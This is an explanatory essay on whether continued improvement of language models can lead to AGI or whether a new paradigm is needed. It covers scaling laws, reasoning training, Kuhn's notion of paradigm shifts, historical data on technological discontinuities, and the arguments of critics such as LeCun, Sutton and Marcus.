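# Can Incremental Improvements to Language Models Add Up to a Paradigm Shift? The Dispute over Scaling and How Its Predictions Have Fared

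## How language models are built and what the disagreement is about

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Language models have improved quickly since about 2020, largely because companies kept enlarging and refining one basic design. Researchers disagree about how capable this approach can make them. Some expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though authors differ on the exact definition. Others think the current design cannot reach AGI and that a different one will be needed.

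### Prediction and loss

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The network learns grammar and geography to the extent that they improve its predictions, without anyone programming them in.

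Most leading models use a network design called the transformer. Before 2017, the strongest designs for language were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped recurrence and relied on a mechanism called attention. For each position in the text, attention computes how relevant the other tokens are and draws information from them in that proportion (in a language model, only from earlier tokens). For example, when a model must choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the old cabinet", "keys" matters more than "cabinet", and attention lets the model use information from "keys" directly. The new design beat the best earlier English-to-German translation results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. It also trained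 much faster because its calculations can run in parallel, which probably mattered more in the long run than the translation score.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers track pretraining with a single number, the loss or log-perplexity, which is the average penalty for mispredicting the next token of text that the model has not seen. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

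In its November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on the company's own code, and that of a 2026 model at about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a geometric mean probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%, and the newer model about 47%. Because the probabilities multiply along a text, the difference grows with length. Over a typical run of ten tokens, the newer model gives the true continuation about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it, and over a hundred tokens about ten billion times.

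The loss cannot fall to zero, since no model could predict human writing perfectly, and nobody knows where the floor lies.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI found that the loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, and saw the loss follow a power law in each, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the depth and width of the network had little effect within a wide range. A formula fitted to such results is a scaling law. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines it, can be written

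L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the model size, data or computing power, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to the measurements. The exponent α is small in many experiments with language models, and that makes progress expensive. Take α = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the computing power then removes about 11% of the loss that remains above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times as much.

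Model size and data also have to grow together. A small model cannot absorb a huge body of text, and a huge model that sees too little text remains undertrained. The scaling law's exponent can differ between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical fit rather than a theorem. The law may not hold at sizes that nobody has tried.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the independent writer Gwern looked back over the two years since publishing *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an early and well-known case for larger models, and wrote that "the curves have not bent". Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, thought it possible that developers would from now on pay ten times as much for a model only slightly better than the last. Both views are consistent with the same curve, which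 relates resources to loss. The curve doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do, which is what most people want to know. OpenAI acknowledges this in its post, which describes the abilities that appeared at particular levels of loss and adds that it was not clear beforehand that they would appear there.

### Post-training, reasoning and agents

A pretrained model continues text, but that alone does not make it useful. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one version, the reward depends on human judgements of which answers are better.

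Another version, called reasoning training, has a model write out intermediate steps and rewards it for reaching correct answers that a computer can check. Carlini describes a well-known case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from its existing model V3. DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to do more of what it had just done when its answer was right, and less when its answer was wrong. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the result with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model that answers at once proposes a sugar cube and then justifies it, while a reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settles on coffee beans.

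Reasoning training complicates the view that a model's loss tracks all of its abilities. In a simplified account of AI development, OpenAI writes that pretraining builds latent abilities and later techniques draw them out. But OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that writing out a chain of reasoning drastically improves what a model can do without lowering its loss at all.

Developers also build agents. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a memory, and repeatedly plan a step, carry it out and look at the result. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window.

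### Three different claims

The question whether "scaling" will lead to AGI usually mixes up three claims:

- Compute alone: more computing power, applied to the present recipe, will suffice.
- Continued improvement: the present approach will suffice if researchers go on improving it, with better data, better training methods and better tools as well as more computing power.
- New approach: language models of the present kind will not get there however much anyone improves them, and AGI requires something different.

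Someone can doubt that more compute alone will produce AGI without believing that AGI needs a new approach. A third position is that continued improvement of existing methods could be enough. Continued improvement is also the best description of what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Reasoning training was a real addition to how models are trained, but developers applied it to the transformers they already had.

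It is hard to find a prominent person who argues that computing power alone is enough. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who calls his view the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, also counts the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at scale, according to Stellar Moments' summary of his February 2026 interview. Showing that computing power alone is not enough therefore does little to refute his position.

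Some of the best-known sceptical remarks have this narrower target. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, quotes two of them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that after an age of scaling the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The article presents both men as seeing scaling as a dead end. Read literally, though, LeCun's "just" leaves room for scaling plus something else, and research with big computers might well be research on better language models. LeCun goes further elsewhere, but Sutskever's sentence alone does not show that he does too.

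The boundary between improving an approach and replacing it is also unclear. Someone who counts reasoning training as a new approach will classify the same facts differently from someone who counts it as an improvement to the old one.

### The two main positions

People who expect continued improvement argue that the methods have kept working as developers scaled them up, that further work on the same kind of model has so far overcome obstacles, and that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady gains as pretraining. Dario Amodei is the best-known proponent of this view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he said "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away.

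The opposing camp holds that predicting text, however well, leaves out something general intelligence needs, but its members disagree about what that is. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, emphasizes continual learning, which means retaining what a system learns from experience after deployment. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another persistent critic, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

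Even LeCun's statements vary in strength. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026 he spoke of "a requirement for new paradigms", which is the full claim that a new approach is necessary. He also allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". That second remark is about speed, and someone who believes in continued improvement could accept much of it.

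Plenty of people hold neither view firmly. In an essay written shortly before joining Anthropic, the computer scientist Carlini suspected that something fundamental would eventually obstruct language models, but admitted to having no idea what. Carlini knew of no law limiting them in the way that physics prevents a tower from reaching the moon, and so thought that both AGI within three years and a five-year plateau were possible. Carlini asked anyone who believes in a limit to name it in advance and say what result would change their mind.

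### Where things stand, and why it matters for AGI

As of December 2026, language models do mathematics at a level that few people expected so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it. Models also write software and carry out many long, complicated tasks without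 supervision. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun grants that current systems excel at coding and mathematics, but points out that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere. Understanding AI cautions that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding, since the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

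How people interpret this unevenness affects when they expect AGI. If continued improvement is enough, forecasters can estimate a rough date by extending the existing trends in language models. If AGI needs a new approach, the date also depends on when somebody finds it, so the trends are less informative. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), disputes the common conclusion that AGI must then be far away. He argues that the new approach might arrive within a few years, when enormous computing power would already be available for it. A sceptic about language models can therefore expect AGI soon, and a believer in them can expect it late if the remaining improvements turn out to be slow or expensive.

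## What would count as a paradigm shift

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's main sense, is a scientific achievement that a community of researchers takes as the model for its further work, as later physicists did with Newton's mechanics. They learn from it which problems are worth solving and what a solution should look like. Kuhn called this work normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Researchers mostly set aside results that don't fit the paradigm, which he called anomalies. If serious anomalies pile up, the field may fall into a crisis, and a paradigm shift happens when its members adopt a rival paradigm.

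Kuhn thought that people on opposite sides of a shift partly talk past each other because they give basic terms different meanings. For astronomers who accepted Copernicus, the word "planet" came to include the Earth and exclude the Sun. A new paradigm also doesn't have to work better at first. Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old one.

By this standard the transformer hardly qualifies. Engineers who switched from LSTMs to transformers kept the same task and compared the two designs on the same translation scores, so users of either design could easily understand each other. The move from hand-written rules to networks that learn from data comes closer, because it changed what researchers thought their job was.

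Writers on AI use "paradigm" much more loosely than Kuhn did. In *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) counts language models and all the known ways of improving them as the current paradigm. Elsewhere in the essay, the paradigm is deep learning as a whole, and "paradigm-shifting" describes a new model that is much better than the last. Ruthenis expects AGI to need a different approach, and allows that this might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or a completely new system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A slight tweak could be a paradigm shift only if the term refers to what the resulting system can do, which is not Kuhn's sense.

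### Alexander's common-ancestor test

Scott Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten treats a paradigm shift as a matter of degree. He places AI systems on a family tree, as biologists do with species, and asks how recent an ancestor a future AGI would share with today's models. His landmarks are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and the language model (2017), chatbots that learn from human feedback (2022) and reasoning at the time of use (2024). Claude Opus 4.7 shares a very recent ancestor with other chatbots, but only a remote one with most other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron.

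The test makes some positions easier to compare. LeCun, as Alexander reads him, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but not language models, which puts the fork between 2010 and 2017. Alexander himself thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. So a good part of the dispute concerns only the last decade or so of the tree. (Alexander also uses the ages of these landmarks to estimate how long the next one might take.)

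The test is weaker because its answer depends on which landmarks go on the tree, and historians of the field choose different ones. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) starts from distributed representations, in which a network represents a concept by a pattern across many units. It traces this idea to work from 1943 and to papers of the 1980s on back-propagation, the method by which networks learn from their errors. Gundersen stresses that this is only one of many ways to tell the story. Alexander's list, by contrast, has no entries between 1967 and 2010.

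The other weakness is that technologies merge far more freely than species do. If a hybrid of the kind Marcus expects included a language model, it would share a very recent ancestor with Claude, even if everything that made it generally intelligent came from its other parts.

### The exchange of March 2025

One commenter on Ruthenis's essay thought Ruthenis underrated gradual improvement. The commenter argued that evolution produced human intelligence in small steps, and that it is hard to identify the period when people became generally intelligent, or the one algorithmic improvement that made modern language models succeed. Further tweaks might therefore lead to AGI, and people might eventually call the result a new architecture even though every step towards it had been gradual.

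Ruthenis replied that evolution and human invention search in different ways. For small changes to add up to something quite different, some common material must be able to express every candidate, and a path of small changes must connect any two candidates, with everything along the path still useful. The common material is the genome for evolution and the network's weights for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those weights during training. Ruthenis argued that technology has no equivalent. Inventors did not reach the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT, and there was no continuous path to transformers from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

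This overstates what evolution can do. A species can reach a point where every small change makes it worse off, and it may never get from there to a better design. Ruthenis's main point doesn't depend on this, though, because invention might still work by leaps even if continuous search sometimes gets stuck.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page, that progress needs only many possible sources of improvement, each of them small once people have found the easy ones, and not a continuous path. His example is the nanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. When he wrote, they had cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, which touched nearly every part of the model and its training. If the effects multiply, the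 average innovation made training about 14% faster. The contest has continued since. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then dropped to 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

The speedrun is good evidence that modest improvements can add up to a large gain. But the final model is still a transformer and reaches the same loss as the first, so the speedrun does not show that tweaks can turn one design into another, which the first commenter had suggested.

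The commenter johnswentworth thought the transformer was a decisive example in Ruthenis's favor, and added that language models had shown no smooth scaling laws before it, despite researchers' efforts. Another researcher disputed both points. A paper from December 2017 had found power-law scaling in LSTM language models without citing the transformer. The transformer had also arrived in stages. Attention was three years older and had already greatly improved machine translation. Self-attention, in which the tokens of a single text attend to one another, came next, and the 2017 transformer paper combined several further ideas. The researcher conceded that a new technology sometimes differs greatly from the one it replaces, and considered neural machine translation, which began to displace complex hand-designed systems in 2014, the best recent example in AI. The researcher expected something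 similar to happen again eventually.

Ruthenis disagreed, arguing that by the same reasoning, cars should have come from improving carriages and breeding better horses, and refrigerators from improving cold cellars. Today's best technology can often be traced back through a series of small improvements, but that series need not include the technologies that were best at the time, just as the long series that led to cars did not include horses.

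Ruthenis then retracted one claim, accepting that there is a continuous space of possible technologies, roughly the space of ideas a human mind can conceive. Ruthenis still expected AGI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour, and to look "continuous-in-retrospect, surprising-in-advance".

Kwa then separated two questions: whether a technology that attracts a lot of investment tends to improve in jumps or with very sharp changes of pace, and whether technologies often give way to rivals of a different lineage. Kwa agreed with Ruthenis that the second happens often, but pointed out that the essay's prediction of an AI takeover within about a year of a new architecture depends mostly on the first. A slight tweak to language models would not be a different lineage anyway.

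Ruthenis welcomed the agreement and said that the original dispute had been about design, not performance. Ruthenis declined to argue further about whether performance would jump, and put little weight on comparisons with other technologies. Ruthenis had opened by claiming that small steps do not lead to new kinds of technology, but ended with the much weaker position that they might lead to AGI, though probably from a starting point that the leading companies are not working on.

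### Continuity of design and continuity of performance

The exchange conflated two kinds of continuity. Design is continuous when each new system is a small modification of the one before it. Performance is continuous when measured results improve without a jump, regardless of how the design changes.

Either can occur without the other. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it but was still a steamship with sails. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, relied on a newly discovered physical process. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

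| | Performance improves smoothly | Performance jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes by small steps | The nanoGPT speedrun, with 21 modest innovations | The *Great Eastern*, about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Design comes from another line | Horses to cars | Conventional explosives to nuclear weapons |

Horses and cars are in the lower left because Kwa judged that cars of around 1910 were only a little better than horses. Kwa also guessed that cars less than doubled the rate at which long-distance travel in the United States was speeding up, since roads, ships and railways were improving too. Refrigeration probably belongs in the same cell. People shipped ice from Maine, then used poor refrigerators that contaminated the ice with ammonia, before good refrigerators arrived. Kwa gave no data for either case, so both placements are informed guesses.

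Ruthenis suggested why the pattern might be common. A new kind of device usually starts out promising in theory and bad in practice, and inventors improve it out of public view. Buyers switch once it is slightly better than the old kind, so the best available product improves smoothly even though its design has changed completely.

This explanation fails where a device is useless until it passes some threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks steady progress in speed and range produced this jump, and that people watching the trends could have foreseen a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. A rival to language models could also produce a sudden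 jump if it were improving quickly but were still, say, too unreliable for anyone to use.

The AI cases are harder to place. Neural machine translation clearly belongs in the bottom row, because the neural systems worked very differently from the hand-designed ones. The neural systems overtook the hand-designed ones very quickly by the standards of 2014, but whether that counts as a jump depends on how fast translation had been improving before.

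The transformer falls between the two rows. Researchers first added attention to recurrent translation systems, and the 2017 design then removed the recurrence. The transformer therefore descends from the leading systems of its day, which makes it a poor parallel to the car and supports the first commenter's idea that an add-on can grow into a new architecture. Removing the recurrence was still a big step. Kwa saw no discontinuity in language models' loss when the transformer arrived, and at most a change in slope.

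Reasoning training could count as a break in the continuity of design if "design" includes the training method, but not if it means only the architecture. Alexander places reasoning beside the transformer on his tree. Whether reasoning counts as a jump in performance also depends on the measure, because it improves a model's answers but not its loss.

This measurement problem also came up in the 2025 exchange, when Kwa challenged anyone who thought language models generalise poorly to build a benchmark that the models could not master until some crucial innovation arrived. Kwa noted that people kept trying, and that models mastered the new benchmarks every year. A commenter called p.b. answered that existing tests suit language models because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to check. The commenter proposed testing whether models could play unfamiliar games, find and complete freelance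 jobs, or earn a degree from a remote university. Kwa agreed that relying on easily checked tasks was a big limitation of METR's own work at the time. Smooth progress on these tasks therefore does not show that progress on other tasks is equally smooth.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) provides the most systematic evidence on whether performance improves continuously. The researchers collected technologies that might have caused a leap, chose a measure for each, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and gathered historical data. They then calculated how far each new data point departed from the earlier trend, in years.

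For example, suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken a hundred years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. It also judged whether each was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

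The study covered 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Those 20 trends had 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Most occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that the jump was not very remarkable. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. On average, these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend.

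Even that figure probably overstates how common jumps are. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain them, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. The results also depend on how one extends a trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper curve that warships of the period seem to fit. Grace adds that much of the data is unreliable, but expects the broad picture to hold.

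The study provides limited evidence about AI. It included two AI trends and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results from an image-recognition contest, though that trend covered just two years. Ten years is also a very high threshold for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts would not have counted an advance worth three years of progress in language models, even though such an advance would matter enormously.

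Changes in the rate of progress may be more relevant than jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, are one example. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, about the limit people thought theory allowed. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year. The first ceramic was surprising mainly because of the theory, and someone watching only the temperature record would have had much less reason to expect the faster progress that followed.

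### Deciding in hindsight

The importance of a new design may thus become clear only after people have developed it. The transformer began as a better translation system, and it has a place on Alexander's tree in large part because developers scaled it up and released ChatGPT over the next five years.

A paradigm shift can also be hard to recognize in hindsight. Kuhn argued that textbooks written after a scientific revolution obscure it by presenting earlier work as a series of steps towards the current view. Something similar could happen with AGI, since engineers can trace almost any successful system back through a series of small improvements.

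That makes it easy for both camps to claim the same outcome as evidence for their view. If AGI came from a language model with one modest change to its architecture, Ruthenis could say that the missing approach had been found, as the essay allowed, and the first commenter could say that tweaks had been enough. The claim that AGI needs a new paradigm can be proved wrong only if the person making it says beforehand what would count as one. More specific claims are easier to test, such as that AGI will not use attention, or that predicting text will not be a major part of its training.

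Continual learning could easily cause such an argument. Suppose a company lets a language model update a small part of its weights every night from the day's work, and the model steadily gets better at its job. Sutton could reasonably say that it now had the ability he had always said language models lacked, and Amodei could just as reasonably call the change another improvement to a language model.

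## The argument that language models are on the wrong track

People who think language models cannot become generally intelligent give different reasons, most often these five. Predicting text does not teach a model how the world works. Imitating people cannot replace learning from one's own actions. A model whose weights are fixed cannot learn while it is being used. Language models are not competent at tasks that differ much from their training data. And reasoning training helps only where answers are easy to check.

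These five claims are separate arguments, so someone who answers one still has to answer the other four. But each supports the conclusion only if today's models lack the ability in question and no addition to them could supply it. The critics say much more about the first condition than about the second.

### Predicting text and predicting the world

LeCun argues that language models lack a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that a system must be able to predict the results of an action before taking it in order to plan well, and that almost none of today's agents can do this. The idea predates his company, and Fortune (2026) traces many current efforts to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

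LeCun bases part of his argument that text cannot supply a world model on a comparison of data volumes. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he estimated that a large model trains on about 30 trillion words, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which a person would need half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes. Children understand within months of birth that things fall and that hidden objects still exist, yet no robot can clear a dinner table. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still making this comparison in July 2026.

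His other reason concerns the method. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and LeCun says that twenty years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed. (He also argues that a language model's errors compound as its output gets longer.)

The comparison with the child is weaker than it looks. Most of what a child sees at one moment is the same as what it saw a moment before, so the child's 10^14 bytes probably contain much less new information than the same quantity of text. If the child's advantage is better data, developers could try giving the same kind of network better data. The point about pixels is a good reason to doubt one way of doing that, but it provides little evidence about what a network can learn from text.

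LeCun's opponent in the debate, the physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown, argued that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, as it did in evolution. Models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. More direct evidence came from a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

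So predicting text can produce a model of the thing the text describes. Sutton replies that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. This difference doesn't matter in Othello, because the moves determine the whole position. But a written recipe leaves out nearly everything a robot would need to know about the kitchen. LeCun's claim is therefore much stronger for housework than for mathematics or software, where the text contains most of what matters and an agent can often run its program and read the result.

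How much this matters depends on what AGI has to do. If it only has to match people at intellectual work, it may never need to do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher. World-model researchers reply, according to the publication Transformer, that office workers also break a large goal, such as entering a new market, into steps and smaller steps. They suspect that language models are unreliable at long tasks because these models represent cause and effect poorly. That is a reasonable guess, but robots' failures at kitchen chores are weak evidence for it.

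### Imitation and experience

Sutton would object to language models even if they knew a great deal about the world. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He argued that a language model learns to imitate what people did in particular situations, and that during a conversation it receives no signal about what it should have said. A reinforcement learning agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward, so it can check everything it has learned against what happens next. Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents that learn mainly in this way will reach superhuman abilities.

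Patel objected that current models already do both. He said that imitation gives them sensible first attempts, some of which succeed, and that reinforcement learning builds on the successes. He argued that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

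Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that they learn a lot by imitation. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

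Patel asked Sutton why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge did not have to be bad, but that in practice it had always turned out badly, because researchers get attached to that approach and then lose to people whose methods make better use of growing computing power. He had made this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. His case against building on language models therefore rests on a historical pattern and a guess about psychology, and he does not claim to have found a technical barrier.

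The pattern is real, but the history of Go fits both sides of the dispute. AlphaGo, which started by learning from human games, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger still by the end of 2017. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt vindicated. But AlphaGo was the first to beat a top player, and Patel (2025) expects AGI to go the same way. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he said that language models will probably reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization.

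Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, makes a version of the argument that is harder to answer. Companies now train models partly on synthetic data, which programs generate. Javed asked Sequoia Capital's interviewers who would produce this data if the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic all went on vacation. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to build a suitable simulation, whereas an agent that learned from experience could just start flying. When one interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations.

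That point about cost is serious, but it gets weaker as language models become able to do the engineers' work, including designing training tasks. Learning from experience is also not necessarily fast. Transformer notes that Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million real miles and still makes strange mistakes, while a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

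### Frozen weights

The claim about continual learning is the easiest to verify, because an ordinary chatbot's weights don't change while people use it. Sutton finds it absurd to expect expertise from something that no longer learns. He argues from the big world hypothesis, which Javed set out in a paper, that no amount of prior training could make up for this. According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. Any agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

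A model with fixed weights can still adapt in some ways. Patel gave the example of a model that starts on a mathematics problem, detects that its approach is wrong and tries another. Agents can also save notes in one session and read them in another. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong page, includes the reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

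Notes can only record what can be put into words, a limitation AI researchers have met before. In the 1970s, they asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules. As Transformer points out, the rules left out any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. Similarly, an agent that relies on notes can write down that a customer prefers short emails, but probably not the judgement that a good salesperson develops over several years.

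This doesn't mean that language models must be abandoned, because the transformer doesn't require developers to freeze the weights. One reason they do so is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material loses much of what it had learned. But Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method from his group that keeps replacing little-used units with new ones. If he is right, developers could try those ideas on a language model. Sutton expects that a small fix won't be enough. When an interviewer asked whether changing a small share of the weights would do, he pointed to all the new concepts that form during a model's original training. That answer concerns how much has to change during use, and it doesn't rule out starting from a language model.

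### The edge of the training data

Marcus has written for nearly thirty years about distribution shift, the tendency of neural networks to fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) cites two papers from that year as proof that reasoning models still have the problem. In one, Apple researchers gave models increasingly large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. In the other, a group at Arizona State University trained small models on artificial letter puzzles and found that the models' step-by-step reasoning broke down on unfamiliar variants.

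Neither paper settles much about the best current models. Critics of the Apple paper pointed out that the largest puzzles required longer written solutions than the models were allowed to produce. The Arizona State models were tiny, and one could expect a network trained on only a few letter puzzles to generalise badly.

Ruthenis goes further than Marcus. *A Bear Case* describes language models as competent only at problems whose solutions appear in the training data, and at problems very similar to those. Ruthenis's evidence is that models can be very good at one task and bad at another that looks almost the same, though any person who could do the first could do the second. On this view, models seem to generalise more widely only because nobody knows what the training data contains.

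Taken literally, this claim is now false, because the training data did not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ruthenis could say that the proof recombined known techniques and so lay in the neighbourhood of existing mathematics, but most human proofs do that too. If the neighbourhood can include the most famous open problem in mathematics, the claim no longer rules out much. To make it testable again, Ruthenis would have to say beforehand which tasks lie outside the neighbourhood.

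The observation behind the claim has held up better. *Understanding AI* raises a similar doubt about whether a model that proves great theorems could plan a wedding. An employer cannot safely assume that a model that succeeds at one job will manage a similar one, which makes the model less useful even if its average ability is high. *A Bear Case* adds that models lose track of long tasks once the situation becomes complicated in ways their memorised templates do not cover. Both weaknesses could mean that the network has stored only isolated solutions, but they could equally mean that it generalises, though less evenly than people do.

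### Where answers are easy to check

Reasoning training depends on automatic checks, which are plentiful in mathematics and software but don't exist for a business strategy or a novel. *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will make models reliable in particular environments without improving them much where checking is hard. It also predicts only limited gains from having other AI models judge the answers or letting a model reason for longer.

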